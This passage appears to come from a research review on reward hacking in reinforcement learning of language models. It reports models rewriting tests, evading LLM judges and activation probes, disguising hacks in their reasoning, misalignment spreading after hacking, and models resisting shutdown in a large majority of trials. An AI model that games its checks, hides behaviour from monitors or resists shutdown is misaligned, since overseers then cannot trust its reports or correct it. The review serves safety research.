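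Fresh samples can make a hack feed on itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a grader that accepts some wrong answers. Suppose that on one problem the model gives a correct answer with probability g and a hack with probability h, and that the grader rewards both equally. If each kind of answer has its own parameter, the logarithm of h/g changes at a rate proportional to

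$$(h - g)(1 - h - g)$$

Training therefore raises the ratio of hacks to correct answers only where hacks are already more common. If the model hacks 10% of the time, the ratio falls when it also solves the problem 35% of the time and rises when it solves the problem only 5% of the time. In the second case, each update strengthens the next. In a neural network, the two kinds of answer share parameters, so training on correct answers can also make hacks more likely, an effect Moya and colleagues call leakage.

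The calculation would explain why hard problems encourage hacking. Before training, about 20% of Qwen3-4B's attempts at the standard problems were correct. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set, on which 49% were correct, the model learned to hack in only six of ten runs, and on average it did so about 70 steps later than on the standard problems.

The choice of policy-gradient algorithm also makes a difference. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with RLOO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, under a deliberately extreme reward. In models with 2 billion parameters, GRPO resisted hacking far better than the other two. At 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest hacking rate, at 45.5%, GRPO was close to it, and RLOO was clearly worse. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to its normalization within groups, which dilutes extreme rewards. All three algorithms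 are on-policy, meaning they learn from the model's own samples, so the source of the samples does not explain the gap. GRPO is still not safe from hacking, as the run_tests experiment shows. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also found the same rise in its measure of hacking with RLOO and GRPO in a 3-billion-parameter model.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether learning to reward hack leads to other misaligned behavior. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using a system prompt that hinted at possible hacks, such as exiting the program before any test runs. They did five runs per condition, and the runs that learned to hack did so about 100% of the time. They then tested the models in unrelated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another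 where it could frame a colleague. On a combined misalignment score, the hacking runs reached 0.25 to 0.36, while runs that never learned to hack showed no similar increase.

According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model became broadly misaligned whether it was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that favoured bad advice or fine-tuned on written examples of bad advice. Reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

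### Hacks in written examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce stored answers. The gradient raises the probability of every token in every example, as though each answer had an advantage of +1. Because the method doesn't compare answers with a group mean or give any of them a negative advantage, it reinforces a hack in the data as strongly as an honest solution.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a few reward-hacking examples in fine-tuning data. In its task, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for the solution and another for the test, and it can change both. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. They fine-tuned models on this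 set and then trained them with GRPO on fresh samples.

After Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included reward hacks, its hacking rate was still close to zero. During GRPO, the model then learned to hack within 100 steps, and its final rate was above 96%. It didn't learn to hack with GRPO alone, and hacking also stayed near zero when the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same GRPO training. In this model, hacking became common only when the stored examples introduced the hack and GRPO then trained the model on its own samples.

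The examples may also have determined which hack the model used. Nearly all hacks by the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test file so that the tests always passed. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered hacking during GRPO, without the examples, instead changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. The two models differ in size as well as training, and either or both could explain the different hacks.

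The models also cheated more on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models mostly cheated by copying expected outputs into their code, a different trick from the one they had learned in training.

Documents can encourage hacking without showing the model any hacked solution. Before training Llama with GRPO, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. They hoped the model would then learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model did describe hacking more favourably, but nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner than without the documents. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55,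 all higher than those of the runs without them.

### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B only on hacked solutions, which passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. It tested four instructions, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Without the instruction at test time, the models hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before training. These results are averages of five runs.

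The gradient still raises the probability of the hack, but it does so given x′, the prompt with the instruction, instead of the ordinary prompt x. If the policy were a table with separate entries for the two prompts, this would not change the answer to x. A neural network uses the same parameters for both prompts, so some of the change carries over.

The instruction can also make the gradient smaller. In the one-parameter example, the gradient of the log-probability was 1 − p. If the model already hacks 90% of the time under x′, the gradient is 0.1, compared with 0.99 for a hack that it writes 1% of the time under x. That would explain why instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. It can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions in the Qwen-2 experiment worked even though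 none of them elicited any hacking before training.

Whether inoculation is off-policy depends on when the instruction is added. Jose and Stastny included it when the model wrote its rollouts and when it learned from them, so their training was on-policy. In one version, they told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same with production training, while Golechha and colleagues (2026) measured no benefit in the models they tested.

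Wichers and colleagues also describe an off-policy version, without testing it. The model writes its answer under x, and the update treats the answer as a response to x′:

$$A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

In 2025, Azarbal and colleagues named this kind of prompt change *recontextualization* and reported that it reduces exploitation of flawed rewards.

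With PPO or GRPO, the effect would depend on the denominator of the importance ratio. Suppose the model gives a token of the hack a probability of 0.02 under x and 0.40 under x′. If the training program uses the probability recorded under x as the denominator, the ratio is 20, far above the usual limit of 1.2, and clipping removes the gradient that would make the token more likely. The update then skips the distinctive parts of the hack, as if they were masked. If the program recomputes the denominator under x′, the ratio is 1 and the token gets its full gradient.

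Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can increase hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout sampled answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed the hacks, and trained the model on the remaining answers under a neutral prompt. The model then hacked more, even though every answer it trained on was honest. The probable cause is the reasoning before the answers, which training also reinforced. According to the discussion of that work, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. One author judged seven of ten sampled traces fairly innocent, so the effect may not depend on openly suspicious reasoning.

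Both ways of changing the prompt are off-policy, but one is meant to reduce hacking and the other increased it. On-policy inoculation has the same purpose as the off-policy version. The effect on hacking depends on whether the model learns to hack only when a prompt permits it or learns to think about hacking under an ordinary prompt.

Inoculation also leaves the hack in the model. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, it nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes its protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as partial. The paper cites evidence by Riché and Warncke that part of the effect comes from training under any fixed prompt, because the model then associates what it learns with that prompt. The content of the instruction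 matters too, since Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write code in C#, worked much worse. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites a finding by Ward and colleagues that statements resembling the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite.

### Replayed successes and stale samples

No published experiment appears to vary only the age of the samples, or only the amount of replay, and measure the effect on hacking. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested staleness up to 1,024, but studied whether training remained stable. *SimHack* (2026) recorded GRPO runs in 31 settings of a coding task in which the model could overwrite the tests. The settings varied the order and choice of problems, the number of rollouts, the learning rate and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, but not the age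 of the samples.

If the learner uses old samples without importance weights, the frequencies g and h in the formula for fresh samples become those of the old model. For example, the old model might have solved a problem 20% of the time and hacked 5% of the time, while the current model solves it 20% of the time and hacks 30%. Training on the old samples would still reinforce correct answers more than hacks, whereas training on fresh ones would reinforce hacks more. Using old samples should therefore slow the spread of a new hack. It should also slow recovery after developers fix the grader, since the old samples contain more hacks than the current model would write.

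Replaying past successes could have a stronger effect, because a buffer that selects rollouts by reward can store hacks along with correct answers. In the run_tests environment, suppose three fresh rollouts fail and earn 0.5 each, so their advantages are zero. If the system adds a stored hack with a reward of 3.5, the mean is 1.25 and the hack gets an advantage of +2.25 before division by the standard deviation. The update then pushes the model strongly towards a hack that it didn't try this time. Repairing the grader doesn't stop this unless the developers also rescore the stored rollouts.

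*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traces training collapse at high staleness to tokens with negative advantages that the current model has become much less likely to write. If hacks were replayed with a penalty, their tokens would fit this description as soon as the penalty began to work. PPO's usual lower limit on the probability ratio would stop them from having any further effect, but a looser limit would let them destabilize training.

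### Penalising, dropping or keeping a flagged rollout

Developers can't detect hacks from the reward alone. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of training, with every answer, probability and gradient, is the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are hacks. Developers need other information, such as a stricter test or a monitor's judgment, and then have to decide what to do with the flagged rollouts.

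The table uses the rewards from the run_tests environment. One group of four rollouts contains a hack, a correct answer and two failures, and the other contains a hack and three failures. Each entry is the hack's reward minus the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation as well would change the size of an entry but not its sign.

| Treatment of the hack | Its reward | Advantage beside a correct answer | Advantage beside failures only |
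|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +1.5 | +2.25 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty of 6 | −2.5 | −3 | −2.25 |
| Drop it before computing the mean | none | none | none |
| Keep it under a changed prompt | 3.5 | +1.5, for the new prompt | +2.25, for the new prompt |

A penalty of 3 gives the hack the same reward as a failure. If no other rollout in the group succeeded, all advantages are zero and the update doesn't discourage the hack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that the larger penalty in the table exactly reverses the push toward the hack in such a group. They also show that the strict check is most useful in the groups with the fewest passing answers, so it should go to those groups first. With 16 rollouts per group and division by the standard deviation, a hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only passing answer, but only 0.25 if it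 is one of 15.

They tested this in the run_tests environment, starting from a model that hacked in 24% of its rollouts. A reliable but resource-intensive check covered about a third of the passing answers. When they used the larger penalty and checked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, 36% to 52% of rollouts were still hacks near the end of training. With the smaller penalty, checking the groups with the fewest passes first was no better than checking random ones.

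A weak penalty can work if the model often solves the task. Khalifa and colleagues gave hacks a reward between 0.25 and 0.75, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failure. A hack still earns more than a failure, but its reward is below the group mean if enough other answers are correct. These penalties kept hacking below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model still learned the task. With the largest penalty, its cheating rate on HumanEval after training was 15% instead of 38%.

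Ordinary monitors miss more hacks than a reliable check does. Wong and colleagues used a larger language model as a judge, which caught 67% of hacks before training and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. With a penalty of 3, a hack then earns an average reward of 3.5 − 0.67 × 3 ≈ 1.5. An honest attempt earns about 1.4 if the model solves 35% of problems, roughly its rate when hacking began. These rewards are almost equal, so even a slightly better way to get past the judge makes hacking worthwhile. They also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, but it caught only 51% of hacks, so a hack earned about 2.0 and an honest attempt 1.3.

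Penalising flagged rollouts left the most hidden hacking. If two answers contain the same hack and only the one without an explanation is flagged, the penalty makes that answer less likely while the other gets full reward, so training reinforces both the explanation and the hack. In the runs with a judge, 29% of hacks were followed by an explanation of the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each without monitoring. In the first three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

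With the probe, the model first relied on hacks that the probe already missed. Later its internal activations changed so that the same text scored 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model learned to evade the probe even though the penalty was its only information about the probe.

Dropping flagged rollouts removes their tokens from the policy gradient, so training does not push against the flagged hacks. With the probe, dropping prevented the change in the model's activations, but hacks that the probe had missed from the start still spread. With the judge, dropping was no better than penalising. The unflagged hacks are still reinforced, and so are the explanations that helped them past the judge.

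Dropping hacks from the training data isn't safe even with a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every hack, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack requires a wrong solution, so a correct solution that also replaces the tests stays in the data with full reward. The update then raises the probability of its tokens, including those that define run_tests(). The model learns to replace the tests whether or not its solution is right, and the update never penalises this when the solution is wrong. Discarding interrupted runs has a similar effect, because the learner gets no penalty for what happened in them.

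Heavier penalties stop more hacking but can damage the model. In the coding task, Wong and colleagues tried a penalty that rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote useless programs that the monitor didn't flag, such as a function that returned its input.

The best results came from changing several things at once. In a medical chat task, the model could hack the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess about the diagnosis. Wong and colleagues lowered the monitor's threshold, used easier questions, and either switched to a stronger judge or dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. Hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task where the model gained reward by inventing details in biographies,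 the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

Telling the model not to hack is a weaker remedy. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models under five prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised it. When questioned, one model recognized the methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

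Training on a hack under a prompt changed to permit it gives the model less incentive to hide the hack. However, the hacking rate under that prompt remains near 100%, as in Jose and Stastny's runs.

### Hacking rates of released models

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 coding benchmark, uses deliberately wrong tests, so any answer that passes must be a hack. According to Khalifa and colleagues, frontier models cheated up to 76% of the time on its realistic versions. Cheating is harder to count when honest answers can pass too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases.

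Developers don't disclose enough about training to explain why some models cheat more than others. An explanation would require knowing, for each model, which graders had flaws, how old the samples were and what happened to flagged rollouts. Public documents cover only parts of this. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek has described its asynchronous generation.

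## How far does the pretrained model decide what is learned?

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and keeps learning until its values settle at an optimum. Language model training meets neither condition. The model's state is all the text so far, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token texts, so a training run can visit only a tiny fraction of the states. Developers also stop long before convergence, and many published experiments end after 200 to 1,000 updates.

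The tabular proofs require exploration to fade slowly enough. A language model, however, explores only because it samples its next token at random, and its output usually becomes less varied during training, whether or not it has tried the alternatives.

A pretrained model already has a usable policy for almost any text, so pretraining can affect what is learned as much as the learning rule does.

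### How often a rare behaviour appears

A policy gradient estimate has terms only for the rollouts in its batch, so it reinforces only what the model sampled. If a behaviour is missing from the batch, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other behaviours.

Suppose each update uses 1,024 rollouts. A behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand appears about once in ten updates, and one with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a thousand. A run of 200 updates would contain about 20 examples of the first, but would have a 19% chance of containing any examples of the second.

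A single example changes little. In the earlier choice between two routes, one parameter z set the probability p of taking a route, and the average update to z was p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, written Δ here. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, p therefore grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx \eta\,\Delta\,p^2 \ \text{ for small } p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} - \eta\,\Delta\,t$$

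where p₀ is the probability before training. The behaviour takes off after about 1/(ηΔp₀) updates, so one that is ten times as rare takes ten times as long. Half of that time passes before p has doubled. Midway to take-off, a behaviour that started at 0.01% would have reached only 0.02%, which a developer would hardly notice.

The source of the samples matters directly here because fresh samples contain only what the current model already does, whereas stored demonstrations can contain actions it would almost never take. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a few such demonstrations were enough to start the hacking that GRPO then reinforced.

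### The optimum under a KL penalty

The penalty that some recipes apply for drifting from a reference model is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. With π₀ for the reference model, here the model before reinforcement learning, the objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

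At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the objective. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every rollout. Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the prior multiplied by the exponential of reward over penalty strength.

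In the route example, the detour earned 0.9 and the direct route 0.5 on average, a gain of 0.4 for avoiding the supervisor. The formula multiplies the odds of the detour by $e^{0.4/\beta}$.

| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Detour's share if the prior is 1 in 10,000 | Detour's share if the prior is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 23% | 0.3% |
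| 0.02 | 485 million | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

A modest change in β determines whether avoidance stays rare or becomes the usual behaviour. The detour reaches 50% at β = 0.043 if its prior is one in ten thousand, and at β = 0.029 if its prior is a hundred times smaller. The prior affects the optimum only through its logarithm, but a prior a hundred times smaller means waiting about a hundred times as long for the detour to first appear in training. A very unlikely behaviour can therefore be optimal under the objective and still never appear in training.

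Actual training often restrains the model less than the formula suggests. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If that is 0.4, a gain of 0.4 counts as 1, and a β of 0.05 works like one of 0.02. Some methods also update the reference model during training. Bai and colleagues keep it fixed for a round of updates and then replace it with the current model, so over several rounds the model can move far from its starting point. If each round reached its optimum, the detour's share at β = 0.1 would be 0.5% after one round, 23% after two and 94% after three. They also point out that penalising only the current token generally omits part of the gradient.

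The original GRPO included the KL penalty, but DAPO and many later recipes omit it. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026), which trains models to retrieve and use written skills, still includes it in its GRPO objective. There seems to be no published count of how many recipes use it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives all its probability to the rollouts with the highest reward, however rare they were at first. The pretrained model then matters only because it affects the course of training.

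### Does reinforcement learning add new behaviour?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Their experiments use mathematics, code and puzzles, but learning to avoid a supervisor or hack a test depends on the same process.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, including several with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training added new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when k is large. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark,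 a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since PPO, GRPO and four others all left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the variety of the base model's solutions.

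The crossing of the curves is less general than it first seemed. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counted a crossing only when there was statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at a small k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at the usual length limits, only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly and failed after a correction for the number of tests. The result also depended on the length limit. On the same 1,000 problems, one model showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a clear one with 32,000. At the lowest limit, 30.6% of the base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's.

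Yang still found real losses on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems where training had made the model repeat one wrong answer. On other equally hard problems, the success rate at least doubled. For example, one base model solved two problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. The base model's probability of success therefore doesn't determine the result for a single prompt, even if it constrains the average.

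Other experiments did find new behaviour. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model simple functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one after another. The model could then apply combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in the training problems. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on a small system of rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning strengthened single steps that were weak in the pretrained model and joined them into complete procedures.

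In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that required both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a problem needed a new strategy. This appears to contradict the results above, but *OMEGA* did not train models on problems that combined the skills, whereas Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model for combining functions. Both results fit the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, if training rewards some successful combinations.

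*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers, using solutions that worked forwards, backwards or both ways, so the available strategies were known exactly. It then applied GRPO to longer problems. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards), while models that had seen both exceeded 95% because they learned which method suited which problem. No new method appeared, but the runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps and used a KL penalty of 0.05, which may have held back unlikely strategies.

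Agents that use tools may have more room to improve. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and the agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. When base models caught up with their trained versions on mathematics, they usually needed more than sixteen attempts, so this result doesn't show that the base model could never match the agent.

The training objective can also matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the usual objective and, in most settings, raised pass@k above the base model's, even at very large k.

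Training may change relatively few decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by GRPO on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy per attempt was 10.0% before training and 19.3% after. They then let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. A sampling method that made the base model's likely answers even more likely recovered none, so training did more than sharpen the base model's existing preferences.

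### Counting successes

Experiments with pretrained models usually can't measure how likely a behaviour was before fine-tuning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing the pretraining data themselves and training small models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes 5% of the time, the hammer is more likely to work after two failures with the key. They varied how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then applied GRPO without a KL penalty.

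In almost every run, the model learned to switch tools for either all nine tested rules or none. It learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs when the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the data, but in none of 90 runs when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, training reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, even though switching would have earned more reward. The key usually worked, so training kept reinforcing it.

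The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win, calculated from the base model before training. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, a one-in-ten chance with 10, and a nine-in-ten chance with 80. A group with two winners had little more effect than a group with one. With the same 102,400 rollouts, nine of ten runs learned the switch when the group size was 4 or 16, compared with one of ten when it was 256. A KL penalty raised the number of groups needed by about half.

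More training made up for rarity. With four or eight times as many rollouts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, where no run had before. Showing the model the same problems repeatedly also helped, because its chance of success on them grew with practice.

The model learned a general habit of changing tools after a failure, so it didn't have to try the hammer on every kind of obstacle. In one run, it never used the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Counting examples of one specific action can therefore underestimate what a model will learn. A model that learns to avoid checks on many ordinary tasks could also avoid a check it has never encountered. The largest model in this study had 85 million parameters, and the figure of 35 is specific to the study's puzzles and training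 settings.

### Is reward what the trained model pursues?

A model that learns a rewarded behaviour isn't necessarily pursuing reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that it usually is not. His essay concerns methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which reward only scales an update, so the agent doesn't have to represent it.

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If a robot always earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, the updates favour a policy that seeks bins as much as one that seeks reward, because both behave the same way in training. In a well-known experiment, an agent had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

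Turner argues that the convergence theorems don't settle what a real agent learns, because they require the agent to try everything. If there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, an algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually have to travel there and take it, but a real agent may never have to. A capable agent might even avoid a reward button on purpose, because pressing it would change the agent's current goals. An on-policy learner can do this because its own choices determine what data it gets.

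The main objection is that graders have flaws, so reward and the intended task differ on some prompts during training. On those prompts, a policy that does what the grader will reward scores higher than one that does the task, so the updates favour it once the model has sampled it. A language model also doesn't have to discover the idea of reward, because its pretraining data covers graders and reinforcement learning. Turner writes in his essay that he had not analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that such a policy might spread because a way of thinking that applies to every task gets reinforced more often than one that suits a single task.

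Better exploration further weakens Turner's argument, because an agent that avoids the reward button cannot choose all of its training data if developers add demonstrations, change prompts or replay earlier successes. The puzzle experiments also show that a model can fail to learn a behaviour only because the training run was too short.

There is now direct evidence that longer training can increase attention to the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before safety training. Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences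 were reversed. The difference between the two copies' code showed which side the model followed. The tendency to follow the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

The late checkpoint's honesty also depended more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task, and whether it kept the promise depended on what the grader supposedly preferred. As a check, Højmark and colleagues compared a model before and after other researchers had trained it to reward-hack. The gap in favour of the grader was 33 points before that training and 86 after.

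This evidence counts against the strong prediction that trained models won't aim at reward, but it doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it follows the grader's preferences for any reason, including to protect some other goal. Turner is still right on the narrower point that a high return doesn't reveal which motive produced it. A model that takes the detour might be avoiding the supervisor or might have learned to prefer that command, and these two kinds of model would behave differently if the supervisor moved to the detour.

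### When the algorithm predicts the result and when the prior does

The algorithm's long-run behaviour is a good guide to what the model learns when the starting model already shows the rewarded behaviour fairly often. If the model takes the detour once in a hundred rollouts, a batch of 1,024 contains about ten examples, and 35 accumulate within four updates. At one in ten thousand, that takes about 340 updates, and at one in a million about 34,000. The threshold of 35 may be quite different for a large model, but sampling alone means that a detour a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as many updates to reach it.

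In the first case, the earlier derivation should hold, and a model trained with ordinary PPO or GRPO should learn to avoid the supervisor, much as Wong and colleagues' model learned to replace its tests. In the last case, the prior predicts the behaviour better than the derivation does, and the model would probably keep taking the direct route even though its algorithm is not safely interruptible. In the middle case, chance plays a large part, so a single run without the behaviour is weak evidence that the next run won't show it.

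A strong KL penalty relative to a fixed reference increases the pretrained model's influence on what is learned, while longer runs, demonstrations and prompts that elicit the behaviour reduce it. Differences between algorithms, such as whether they handle a stopped run correctly, matter only if the model samples the alternatives often enough for the algorithm to compare them.

The prior can also change before reinforcement learning begins. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but raise the rate of some unrelated behaviour. They found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read the data picked out the side effect 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Ye and colleagues looked for these sets deliberately,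 so the number of sets they found doesn't indicate how often ordinary data has such effects. Still, a behaviour's probability measured before fine-tuning may be out of date afterwards.

Small probabilities are also hard to measure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate them exactly because their games allowed only a few valid actions at each step. A language model can express the same behaviour in too many ways to enumerate, so developers usually have to sample. They would need about three million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour once, which is about the number used in 2,900 training updates of 1,024 rollouts each. A long training run can therefore find and reinforce a behaviour that tests of the starting model missed.

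## Do language models learn to resist being stopped, and does reinforcement learning cause it?

In the route example, a supervisor stopped the agent during training, the stops lowered its returns, and the agent learned to take the detour. In tests of finished language models, by contrast, the model reads partway through a task that a shutdown is coming, and researchers record what it does next. Its parameters don't change during the test, so its response depends on its earlier training and on the wording of the prompt.

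### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials of this kind with thirteen models. As Thorstad describes the study, each model solved a series of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

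The rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the message said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

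However, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal governance of AI agents, some models in the same study interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Most models also resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and ranks above the user's messages.

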